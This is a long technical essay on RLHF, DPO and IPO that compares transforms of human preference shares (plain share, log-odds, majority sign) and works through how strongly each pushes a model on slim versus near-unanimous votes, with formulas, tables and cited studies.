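# How Hard to Push an AI Model on a Slim Majority Preference

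## From a share of votes to a push on the model

Preference training is the stage of building an AI language model in which developers adjust it towards responses that people like. By then the model has learned to continue a passage by training on a very large body of text, and has usually learned to answer questions by training on expert examples. People compare pairs of the model's responses and vote for the better one, and an algorithm changes the model so that responses like the winning ones become more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Voters often disagree, so the procedure needs a rule for how much a divided vote changes the model, and that rule determines how much a slim majority counts.

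A student asks a model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new date; the other suggests saying you were busy, and that professors have to deal with it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of responses to show what preference data look like. Suppose that 99 people in 100 prefer the apology. Suppose also that another prompt asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, that one response argues it is and the other that it is not, and that people split 51 to 49. A majority favours one response in both cases, but how much harder should developers push the model towards it on the email than on the question about meat?

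### Votes, shares and the reference model

A single vote records a prompt, two responses, and which response one person preferred. The preference share, p, is the fraction of people who prefer one response to the other for a given prompt, so the other response has a share of 1 − p. Developers estimate p from votes, often only a few per pair. For now, we will assume that they know p exactly.

The share p can also be expressed as a majority margin or as log-odds. The majority margin, 2p − 1, is the share for a response minus the share against it. It is 0.02 for the meat question and 0.98 for the email. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at an even split, about 0.04 at 51 per cent, about 4.6 at 99 per cent, and infinite at unanimity.

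Most prompts allow far more than two responses, so how well a response does depends on which rivals it is compared with. The rivals come from a distribution called the comparison pool, which is often the model's own outputs. A response's win rate is its average preference share against a rival drawn at random from that pool. Voting theorists call this the Borda score, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) connects that rule to standard RLHF.

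The reference model is the model as it stood before preference training. Developers want to keep most of what it has learned, so they charge the training process for moving away from it. The charge rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, and average this over the responses that the trained model gives. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The KL penalty, τ, is the price per unit of divergence, so a smaller τ means a harder push. (Many papers write β for this price, and Halpern and colleagues write β for its inverse.)

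### The general objective and its solution

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put these pieces into one formula. For each prompt, training seeks the response probabilities π that maximise

E[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E stands for an average, y is a response from the model in training, y′ is a rival from the comparison pool, p(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′, and π_ref is the reference model. The transform, Ψ, is the function that turns a preference share into the quantity that training maximises. The only condition on Ψ is that it never decreases, so a larger share cannot count for less.

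Three transforms show the range. The plain share is Ψ(p) = p, and training with it maximises the win rate minus the KL penalty. Azar and colleagues propose this version, which they call identity preference optimisation (IPO). The log-odds transform is Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The sign of the majority sets Ψ(p) to +1 above one half, −1 below it and 0 at a tie. Averaging the sign over the pool gives a response's head-to-head wins minus its losses, which is the basis of the Copeland voting rule.

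Most existing practice implicitly uses the log-odds transform. In standard RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, which scores each response. They assume that p is the logistic function of the difference between two scores, which is known as the Bradley-Terry model. On a single pair, the score difference that best fits the votes is the log-odds of the share, up to a constant scale (An, Nakshbandi and Du, *Differential Voting*, 2026). Azar and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF has the same optimum as the general formula with log-odds. So does direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works from the votes without a separate reward model.

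The general objective has an exact solution. Write g(y) for the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over the rivals in the pool. Then the best probabilities are

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes them add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each response's old probability by the exponential of its average transformed share, divided by τ. The proof is short. Divide the objective by τ and write out the KL term. What remains is the average, over the model's responses, of log[π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / π(y)]. The numerator equals Z · π\*(y), so the whole expression is log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*). The constant log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at π = π\*.

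The transform applies to each pair before the results are averaged, so taking the log-odds of a win rate would give a different number.

### Two responses

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, y with share p and y′ with share 1 − p, and that the pool contains each of them half the time. Half the time y meets a copy of itself, which counts as an even split. So

g(y) = ½Ψ(½) + ½Ψ(p)  and  g(y′) = ½Ψ(½) + ½Ψ(1 − p)

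Subtracting one from the other removes the Ψ(½) terms, and the solution above gives

log[π\*(y)/π\*(y′)] = log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + [Ψ(p) − Ψ(1 − p)] / 2τ

The last term, the push, is how far training moves the odds of one response against the other, on a logarithmic scale, from the reference model. It is (p − ½)/τ for the plain share, logit(p)/τ for log-odds, and 1/τ for the sign of the majority, whatever the majority's size. With these three transforms, the push is the same for any mixture of the two responses in the pool. For a unanimous preference under the plain share, the formula gives 0.5/τ, which matches the result Azar and colleagues work out.

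The table lists how often the trained model gives the favoured response when the reference model gives each response half the time and τ = 0.1.

| Transform | 51 per cent prefer it | 60 per cent prefer it | 99 per cent prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| Log-odds | 59.9% | 98.3% | nearly 100% |
| Sign of the majority | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.995% |

The view on eating meat that 49 per cent of people prefer appears in about one output in 22,000 under the sign transform, compared with nearly half of outputs under the plain share.

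In the log-odds row, a push of logit(p)/τ multiplies the reference model's odds by (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ), where 1/τ is 10. A 60–40 split has odds of 1.5 to 1, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, so a fairly mild preference becomes about 58 to 1 in the outputs.

The plain-share row comes from weighing the gain in win rate against the KL penalty. Moving the model from 50 to 99.3 per cent adds a penalty of about 0.065 on any prompt. On the email question, this move raises the win rate by 0.24, which far outweighs the penalty. On the meat question, it would raise the win rate by only 0.005, less than the penalty, so training stops at 52.5 per cent.

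The push changes the model's odds, so where the model ends up also depends on where it began. If the reference model gives the favoured response 10 per cent of the time, a 60 per cent share of votes raises that to 23 per cent when the push uses the plain share and to 87 per cent when it uses log-odds.

All these figures describe the optimum, but a real training run can stop somewhere else. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a small Qwen model at a fixed learning rate with several values of the DPO coefficient that corresponds to τ. The model moved further from its reference with a coefficient of 0.002 than with 0.01, as the theory predicts (a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54). With a much smaller coefficient, the model stayed close to where it started, because the coefficient also scales the size of each training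 step. Some pipelines also normalise the rewards separately for each prompt, which changes the push on the model too.

### What τ cannot change

τ is measured in units of Ψ, and the three transforms have different units, so τ = 0.1 does not mean the same thing in each row of the table. The table therefore doesn't rank how hard the transforms push on slim majorities, at least for the plain share and log-odds. Developers also tune τ, and Kruzhilov notes that DPO results are highly sensitive to it.

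Near an even split, logit(p) is approximately 4(p − ½). This approximation is about 1 per cent too low at a share of 60 per cent and 9 per cent too low at 75. For slim majorities, then, log-odds is about four times the share's distance from one half, and making τ four times as large cancels the difference. With log-odds and τ = 0.4, the favoured response appears in 52.5 per cent of outputs at a 51 per cent share and 73.4 per cent at a 60 per cent share. The plain share with τ = 0.1 gave 52.5 and 73.1 per cent. Someone who saw the model's answers only on closely divided questions could hardly tell which transform its developers had used.

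The difference appears when the preference is nearly unanimous. With these settings, the rude reply to the professor appears about once in 135 outputs under the plain share, and about once in 98,000 under log-odds. The cause, which Azar and colleagues describe, is that log-odds rewards a small gain near unanimity as much as a larger gain near an even split. For example, a rise from 99 to 99.3 per cent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 60.

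The transform therefore determines how large the push on a 51 per cent share is relative to the push on a 99 per cent share. τ divides both pushes, so it cancels out of the ratio. We can see the effect by choosing τ separately for each transform so that all three treat the email question alike.

| Transform | τ | 51 per cent prefer it | 60 per cent prefer it | 99 per cent prefer it | Push at 51 ÷ push at 99 |
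|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 0.10 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% | 1/49 |
| Log-odds | 0.94 | 51.1% | 60.6% | 99.3% | about 1/115 |
| Sign of the majority | 0.20 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 1 |

Once both transforms push equally hard on near-unanimous questions, log-odds pushes less than half as hard as the plain share on slim majorities, which reverses their earlier order. The sign transform pushes equally hard on majorities of any size, whatever the value of τ. Developers could raise τ until a 51 per cent majority moved the model only to 52.5 per cent, but a 99 per cent majority would then also move it only to 52.5 per cent.

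This argument holds only if τ is the same for every prompt, which is generally the case in practice. According to *MixDPO* (2026), existing methods typically use one fixed coefficient for all training examples. A developer who set τ for each prompt based on the vote would in effect be choosing a new transform.

With three or more responses, the ratio can also determine which response ranks first. Suppose that A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, B beats C by 99 to 1, and the pool contains all three in equal numbers. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other response. But under the plain share, B has a win rate of 66 per cent and A only 51, because B's lopsided win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. Log-odds also ranks B first, by a wider margin, while the sign transform ranks A first. Under the plain share, lowering τ only concentrates the outputs further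 on B.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained without a KL penalty against an opponent that always picks the most damaging rivals, rather than against a fixed pool. It proves that any transform then selects the Condorcet winner, provided that it gives every majority at least the value of an even split and every minority less. The plain share of votes meets this condition, so even it would choose A. But RLHF, DPO and IPO all compare responses with a fixed pool, so the ratio matters for them.

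### Why the ratio is a question of values

No quantity of votes will reveal whether 51 per cent should count for 1/49 as much as 99 per cent, or 1/115, or just as much. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, come close to proving this. They looked for ways of evaluating a model that are faithful to preference data, and set two requirements. On a single pair, a larger share must give a larger value; and prompts, responses and rivals must count in proportion to how often they occur. Every evaluation that meets both requirements is an average of some strictly increasing function of the preference share, and any strictly increasing function will do. The plain share and log-odds both pass, along with infinitely many others. (The sign transform fails, since it gives 51 and 99 per cent the same value.)

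Letting results settle the matter, as an engineer might suggest, has some merit. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, how well the optimisation succeeded predicted performance better than choices that change the optimum did. But their framework measures performance by win rate, which barely changes with what a model does on closely divided questions. On the meat question, a model that gives the two responses equally often has a win rate of 50 per cent, and one that always gives the majority's response has a win rate of 50.5 per cent. A developer who compared models by win rate alone could move from one to the other without noticing.

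A statistician might answer that log-odds is the correct estimate if votes are noisy readings of a single underlying quality. That describes the email reasonably well, but it is much less convincing for the ethics of eating meat, where the 49 per cent have not misread anything. Halpern and colleagues argue that, when people disagree in this way, fitting one score to their votes amounts to choosing an aggregation rule "with inherent normative tradeoffs". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) extends the point to loss functions in general, describing each of these formulas that training minimises as an implicit rule for collective decisions. A developer who uses the standard loss therefore adopts a ratio of about 1/115, even without thinking about voting.

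There are six main views on how a divided vote should count, and according to some of them, no function of p could be enough.

- Defenders of log-odds hold that votes are noisy evidence of quality, so a 99 per cent share indicates a far larger difference in quality than a 51 per cent share does.
- Defenders of the plain share hold that every vote should count the same, so that a rise from 51 to 52 per cent is worth exactly as much as a rise from 98 to 99.
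- Majority rule gives the decision to whichever response more than half of people prefer, and Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's verdict before training.
- Proportionality starts from the finished model's outputs and asks that a response with 51 per cent support make up about 51 per cent of the answers, which log-odds happens to achieve for two responses when the reference model is uniform and τ is exactly 1; *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) pursues proportionality for any number of responses.
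- The case for intensity is that how much people care should count alongside which response they prefer, and a share cannot show this: as Halpern and colleagues point out, one comparison per person does not distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences.
- Restraint means pushing less where opinion is split, or not at all, and leaving the model close to its reference on such questions.

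## Using log-odds, because shares are noisy readings of quality

The case for log-odds assumes that one reply to the professor is better than the other by some definite amount, and that each voter estimates that amount with some error. If the replies are far apart in quality, errors rarely reverse a vote and nearly everyone picks the better one. If they are almost equal, small errors decide the votes and the share ends up near one half. The share is therefore a noisy measurement of the gap in quality, and developers should use log-odds to convert it back into that gap before they train on it. On this view, the push is larger on the email question because the gap in quality is larger, and each of its voters gets no more weight than a voter on the question about meat.

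### From quality to log-odds

The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. Give each response y a quality r(y). A voter perceives r(y) plus a random error, perceives the rival's quality with an independent error of the same kind, and votes for whichever seems higher. Assume that the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The exponential of minus the perceived quality then behaves like the waiting time on a clock that rings at random, at a rate of exp(r(y)), and the response that seems better is the one whose clock rings first. A clock's chance of ringing first is its share of the combined rate, so

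p(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

The odds, p/(1 − p), are then exp(r(y) − r(y′)), and taking logarithms gives

log[p/(1 − p)] = r(y) − r(y′)

Log-odds therefore recover the difference in quality exactly. The two replies to the professor are 4.6 units apart and the two views on meat 0.04, which gives the ratio of 1/115.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The paper lists more than twenty ways to derive it. One, from 1955, starts from the requirement that odds multiply, so if y₁ beats y₂ by 3 to 1 and y₂ beats y₃ by 3 to 1, then y₁ should beat y₃ by 9 to 1.

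Developers never compare most pairs of responses, so they have to work out the missing shares from the ones they have. This is a practical reason to use log-odds, which developers can add along a chain of comparisons. Suppose there are four responses, and each is preferred to the next 75 per cent of the time. Adding log-odds predicts that the first will be preferred to the second, third and fourth 75, 90 and 96 per cent of the time. If developers treated the plain share as a measure of quality and added distances from one half instead, they would get 75, 100 and an impossible 125 per cent.

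### What RLHF and DPO maximise

The same identity explains Azar and colleagues' result that RLHF maximises log-odds when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The general objective scores each response by its log-odds, averaged over rivals from the comparison pool. Under Bradley-Terry, each of those log-odds is r(y) − r(y′), so the average is r(y) minus the average quality of the pool. That pool average is the same for every response, so it does not affect the optimum. This leaves the average of r(y) minus the KL penalty, which RLHF maximises. The push between two responses therefore does not depend on which rivals the developers included, whereas with the plain share it does.

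DPO reaches the same optimum without a reward model. The push between y and y′, written h, equals [r(y) − r(y′)]/τ at the optimum for a given reward. DPO therefore substitutes τh for the difference in quality in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each vote for y adds a loss of −log σ(τh), and each vote for y′ adds −log σ(−τh), where σ is the logistic function.

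If 51 of 100 votes on the question about meat favour one view, each of those 51 pulls h upwards with a force proportional to 1 − σ(τh), and each of the other 49 pulls it down with a force proportional to σ(τh). h starts at 0, where every vote pulls with a force of one half, so the majority's two extra votes move h upwards. As h rises, the majority's votes pull less and the minority's pull more. The forces balance when σ(τh) = 0.51, because 51 × 0.49 equals 49 × 0.51. τh is then 0.04, the log-odds of the share. With τ = 0.1, the push h is 0.4, which gives the 59.9 per cent of outputs found earlier.

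The loss fixes only the ratio between the two responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both responses can lose probability to a third while their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

### How the noise sets the ratio

Noisy readings can have errors that follow distributions other than the Gumbel. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that errors follow the normal distribution. The share is then the normal cumulative distribution function of the quality gap, and the inverse of that function, called the probit, recovers the gap from the share. The probit is 0.025 at a share of 51 per cent and 2.33 at 99 per cent, a ratio of about 1/93. Other assumptions about the error in a comparison give other transforms.

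| Error in a comparison | Transform that recovers the gap | Push at 51 ÷ push at 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform within a fixed range | Plain share | 1/49 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | Probit | about 1/93 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Log-odds | about 1/115 |
| Cauchy, where huge errors are common | Tangent of π(p − ½) | about 1/1,000 |

Only an enormous gap in quality can produce a 99 per cent share when huge errors are common, but a moderate gap is enough when errors have a fixed limit.

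We can seldom tell from votes which row is right. Hamilton and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models usually fit data about equally well. If we scale the two models to agree on slim majorities, a quality gap that produces a 99 per cent majority under Bradley-Terry produces 99.8 per cent under Thurstone. To tell the models apart, developers would have to distinguish one dissenter in 100 from one in 500, but they often have only a few votes per pair. The choice between 1/93 and 1/115 matters little in practice. But someone who prefers log-odds to the plain share because they believe it is the correct estimate is relying on an assumption about rare errors that the votes hardly test.

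Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average quality even if it assumes the wrong shape for the noise, provided that the noise is independent, has the same distribution for every response, and makes small errors possible. Under these conditions, assuming the wrong shape distorts only the sizes of the gaps between responses, and so the strength of each push.

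Using log-odds this way also assumes that voters judge the quality developers have in mind. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using short clips of behaviour in a simulated grid world. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. This would mean preferring a clip of a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit to one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best available decisions. Their model kept the logistic noise but replaced total reward with this measure. It predicted people's choices better, and training on it produced behaviour that suited people better. Log-odds therefore measure a gap in whatever voters were judging, which may not be what developers want more of.

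### When the votes are unanimous

At a share of 100 per cent, the log-odds are infinite. Azar and colleagues point out that the best model then never gives the losing response, whatever the value of τ. This happens in DPO because, with no votes for the losing response, the loss keeps falling as h grows.

True unanimity is rare, but a few votes are often unanimous even when the population is not. Azar and colleagues note that a true share of 0.8 can easily look like 1. At that share, three voters would all choose the favoured response 51 per cent of the time. On the question about meat, three voters would all agree about a quarter of the time, and in 47 per cent of those cases they would agree on the minority's view. With a single vote per pair, every pair looks unanimous. A method meant to push gently on slim majorities can therefore push without limit on a question that divides people almost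 evenly, and when it does, it pushes in the wrong direction nearly half the time.

Azar and colleagues simulated this with three responses, a, b and c, and one vote on each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained a very small model on these votes for 18,000 steps, ten times for each value of τ. With DPO, the model ended up always giving a, however large τ was, whereas with their own method, IPO, it stayed near the reference when τ was large. They also report that if a response never wins, DPO drives its probability to zero at any τ. The dataset they print for that case omits the losing response, so DPO would not push its probability in either direction, but the claim holds for any response that appears in the votes and always loses. Such responses are likely to be common, since one that developers sample only once or twice may easily never win.

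Fitted scores are finite only if, however we split the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Hamilton and colleagues take this condition from the mathematician Lester Ford. In the simulation a never lost, so its score had no upper limit, and neither did DPO's push toward it. If the single vote between a and c had gone to c, each response would have had one win and one loss, all three fitted scores would have been equal, and DPO would have left the model at its reference.

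Azar and colleagues argue that in standard RLHF, the reward model's scores stay finite in practice because developers regularise the model, meaning that they penalise extreme values, and because it underfits the votes. The finite scores allow the KL penalty to work. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection, though developers can still stop training early. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) still describes over-optimisation in preference learning as a well-known problem. It proposes training several models on separate parts of the data and favouring responses on which the models agree.

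Regularisation does keep RLHF's pushes finite, but partly by making it less of a log-odds method. Suppose developers fit two scores to one pair, and add to the average loss per vote a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores. A unanimous vote then gives a gap of 2.13 between the scores, the same gap that an unpenalised fit would give for a share of 89 per cent. A 99 per cent share gives a gap of 2.06, and a 51 per cent share gives 0.033. The push at 51 per cent is therefore 1/62 of the push at 99 per cent, which is closer to the ratio of 1/49 from plain shares than to the 1/115 from log-odds.

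### When people differ in their values

The other main objection is that people may disagree because they want different things, as on the question about meat, so their votes may not measure a shared quality. Developers can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to such votes, and one can prove what the fit will produce.

Fix a prompt and let each response have its own score, free of the others. With y and y′ drawn from the comparison pool, the fit minimises

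L(r) = −E[ p(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) ]

At a minimum with finite scores, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. Working it out gives

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of p(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side is the win rate of y, and the left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the pool. This function is the same for every response and always rises with t. The left-hand side is f(r(y)), so the win rate of y equals f(r(y)). One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher win rate. The proof does not depend on where the shares came from, so it covers noisy voters, voters with opposed values, and any mixture of the two.

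The equation goes back to Zermelo, whose fitted ratings predict exactly as many wins for each player as the player actually had. Halpern and colleagues trace its history through Bradley and Terry, Ford and others, who all assumed that the shares came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the result in roughly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF and proved that it also holds with a penalty on squared scores when every pair is equally common in the data. In that case, regularisation removes the infinities without changing the order.

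A fitted reward keeps the order of the win rates and changes only the spacing. The general objective with log-odds averages the true log-odds of each pair, which can change the order. The two agree when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Wills and colleagues show that it holds exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. They also show that a larger network does not help when preferences fail this test, because no set of scores can reproduce them.

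Odds don't multiply if, for example, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 99 to 1, and A beats C by 90 to 10. Multiplying the first two odds gives about 149 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 9 to 1. If the three responses are equally common in the pool, A's win rate is 67 per cent and B's is 63 per cent.

| Method | Response ranked first | Push between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain share | A | 0.04/τ towards A |
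| Fitted reward (RLHF or DPO) | A | 0.20/τ towards A |
| Average of true log-odds | B | 0.53/τ towards B |

Most people prefer A to B, but B's near-unanimous win over C dominates its average log-odds. At τ = 0.1, averaging the log-odds would multiply the odds of B against A by about 200, while RLHF and DPO would multiply the odds of A against B by about 7. RLHF and DPO share a row because they have the same optimum whenever a finite fit exists, even if the model does not hold, as Azar and colleagues prove.

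The theorem also conflicts with one of Azar and colleagues' simulations. They report that, of four responses, DPO favoured one that beats a single rival by 99 to 1 but loses to the other two by 75 to 25, and they attribute this to the lopsided win. That response has a win rate of 50 per cent, while another beats every rival by 75 to 25 and has a win rate of 69 per cent. If each pair is equally common in the data, the DPO optimum must push hardest towards the response with the 69 per cent win rate.

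A Bradley-Terry fit keeps only the order of the win rates and a spacing derived from them, and discards the rest of the pattern of votes. According to *To stay discovered* (2018), the fit replaces that pattern with the set of shares that has the greatest entropy among all sets with the same win rates, so it assumes as little as possible beyond them. The fit also depends on which comparisons developers collect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the model is false, the fit finds the nearest shares that some set of scores could produce, weighting each pair by how often it appears. So log-odds lose the independence from the pool that made them attractive just when people's values conflict.

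Real reward models depart further from the theorem because the same parameters score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a simple linear reward model scores one response below another, even though every voter prefers the first.

Polarising responses cause a different problem. The guarantee that the fit ranks by average quality required the noise to have the same distribution for every response, and a response that some people love and others dislike violates this. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response a is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest. Response b is worth 3 to 90 per cent of people and 1 to the others, and c is worth 2 to everyone. People vote without any error. Response a has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers it to each rival. But b has the highest win rate, because it beats c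 by 90 to 10, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts b first. (How much welfare such a fit can lose is a question for the section on how much people care.)

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a dataset mixes two standards of judgement. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 on comparisons labelled for helpfulness, harmlessness, or a mixture of the two. Using prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The model trained on harmlessness alone did so 3.7 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the mixture 25.1 per cent. The labels in the mixture disagreed because they followed two sets of instructions, but a single score had to compromise between them as if the disagreement were noise.

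The question about meat has only two responses, so these complications about order don't arise, and the fit returns the log-odds of the 51 per cent share, 0.04. But two quite different populations could produce that share. In one, everybody finds the responses almost equally good and votes nearly at random, and 0.04 is a good estimate of the small difference in quality they all perceive. In the other, 51 per cent of people favour one view, 49 per cent favour the other, and each person votes for their own side 99 times in 100. Each voter then sees a gap of 4.6 in one direction or the other, and 0.04 reflects only the relative size of the two camps. The section on what a 55 per cent share measures takes up the empirical question of how much real disagreement is of the first kind. To the extent that it is of the second kind, noise is no reason to prefer log-odds to any other way of counting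 the camps.

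## Using the plain share, because every vote should count the same

When people vote for opposite answers because their values differ, each vote is a claim about what the model should say. Defenders of the plain share hold that no claim should weigh more than another. Suppose one person in a hundred changes sides. The share might rise from 50 to 51 per cent on an evenly split question, or from 98 to 99 on a nearly settled one. Both changes leave one more person in a hundred satisfied, so both should add the same amount to the push. The plain share adds 0.01/τ in each case. Log-odds adds 0.04/τ in the first case and 0.70/τ in the second, about 18 times as much, only because so few people were left on the losing side.

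Training with the plain share amounts to counting votes. If 100 people were asked, on every prompt, whether they prefer the model's answer to a rival from the comparison pool, the objective, apart from the KL penalty, would depend only on the total number who say yes. Gaining one vote on the email question and losing one on the question about meat would leave that total unchanged. Only a linear transform has this property, because if one extra vote is worth the same everywhere, the graph of Ψ must be a straight line. τ can absorb the slope of that line, so τ is all that is left to choose.

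Unlike the case for log-odds, this argument needs no assumption about the errors people make. It does assume that one satisfied person is worth as much as any other, however much each of them cares. (If errors are uniform within a fixed range, the plain share also tracks average welfare, as the section on how much people care explains.)

### Identity preference optimisation as a regression

Azar and colleagues turned this objective into a training method, IPO, which works directly from votes. As before, h is the push between y and y′. At the optimum for the plain share,

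h(y, y′) = [w(y) − w(y′)] / τ

where w is the win rate. Developers don't know the win rates, but each vote gives a rough reading. IPO scores a vote as 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, and penalises the squared distance between h and that score divided by τ. Each vote enters the loss twice, once from the winner's side and once from the loser's. If h now stands for the push towards the winner, the average of the two penalties is

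½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is constant, so IPO is a regression in which every vote has the same target, a push of 1/(2τ) towards the winner.

Now take 100 votes on the question about meat. For 51 of them the target is 1/(2τ), and for the other 49 it is −1/(2τ). The value that minimises the squared error is the average of the targets:

(51 − 49)/100 × 1/(2τ) = 0.01/τ

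With τ = 0.1, the push is 0.1, which gives the 52.5 per cent of outputs found earlier. On the email question, the same average is 0.49/τ.

In DPO, a vote for the winner always increases the push, though by less and less, whereas in IPO even votes for the winner reduce the push once it exceeds 1/(2τ). A unanimous pair therefore settles at that value. This limits the damage from a small sample that happens to agree, but the damage can still be large. At τ = 0.1, three votes that happened to favour the same view on meat would move the model from 50 to 99.3 per cent. The averaging that keeps IPO's push small for slim majorities works only if the model is trained on enough votes on the same question, or on questions similar enough for it to generalise between them.

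With three or more responses, the pushes between pairs have to add up, so the push towards A over C must equal the push towards A over B plus the push towards B over C, even if the vote margins don't add up this way. In the earlier example where A beats B by 60 to 40, those votes alone would give a push of 0.1/τ. But B does so well against C that its win rate almost matches A's, and IPO pushes towards A over B by only 0.04/τ. Azar and colleagues prove that the regression on single votes gives these win-rate differences, provided that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool. IPO therefore ranks responses by win rate, as a Bradley-Terry fit does by the theorem in the last section. The two methods differ only in how far apart they place the responses.

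The regression also doesn't constrain responses that nobody compared. In an example from Azar and colleagues' appendix, the reference model gives three responses equally often, but the pool contains only two of them. The votes fix the ratio between the probabilities of those two, and the third can have any probability. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that such gaps are almost always present in practice, so neither IPO nor DPO reliably keeps the model near its reference. They propose a separate term that rewards the model for reproducing the data used to train the reference model.

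Experiments give little reason to choose between the plain share and log-odds. Zhang and Ranganath trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets, using the plain share, log-odds and the plain logarithm of the share. They tried four values of τ and three ways of estimating the shares, and measured each trained model's win rate over the model it started from. Win rate ought to favour the plain share, since it is exactly what the plain share maximises, but no transform was consistently ahead. The best runs with the plain share scored 69.9 and 66.7 per cent on the two datasets, and the best with log-odds scored 70.5 and 66.7.

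The plain share was steadier on one dataset, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. With τ at 0.1 or below, its win rates ranged from 65 to 70 per cent, against 42 to 70 for log-odds. On the other dataset, the ranges were 52 to 67 for the plain share and 44 to 67 for log-odds. These runs used reinforcement learning rather than IPO's regression, and the results were erratic, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

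### The cost of a limit on the push

The plain share's limited push is a drawback when nearly everyone rejects a response. At τ = 0.1, even after a unanimous vote, the model still gives the losing response about once in 150 outputs if it started by giving both equally often. The plain share also pushes almost equally hard against a response that one person in 100 prefers (0.49/τ) and one that only one in 10,000 prefers (0.4999/τ). Log-odds pushes twice as hard against the second as against the first.

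Developers can lower τ to suppress such responses further, but this also increases the push on closely divided questions. In the earlier comparison, log-odds made the rude reply to the professor far rarer than the plain share did, while pushing hardly any harder on slim majorities. To make the reply equally rare with the plain share, developers would need a τ of about 0.043. The majority's response would then appear in 56 per cent of outputs when its share is 51 per cent, up from 52.5 per cent, and in 91 per cent when its share is 60 per cent, up from 73 per cent.

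A defender of equal votes could answer that developers shouldn't rely on votes to rule out dangerous responses. That is reasonable for a short list of known dangers, but it is harder to apply to the many ordinary mistakes that almost everyone would reject and nobody has listed.

### Margins and ratios in voting theory

Voting theorists face a similar choice when they measure how decisively one candidate beats another. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, calls margin and ratio the most intuitive measures. If N(a, b) is the number of voters who strictly prefer a to b, then

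margin = N(a, b) − N(b, a)  and  ratio = N(a, b) / N(b, a)

When everyone has a preference, the margin divided by the number of voters is 2p − 1, where p is the plain share. This is twice the plain share's distance from one half. The logarithm of the ratio is the log-odds. A 51–49 victory has a margin of 2 and a ratio of 1.04, and a 99–1 victory has a margin of 98 and a ratio of 99. Here too, unanimous votes are a problem for ratios because they require dividing by zero, so Schulze has to add a special clause to count a 5–0 victory as stronger than a 3–0 one.

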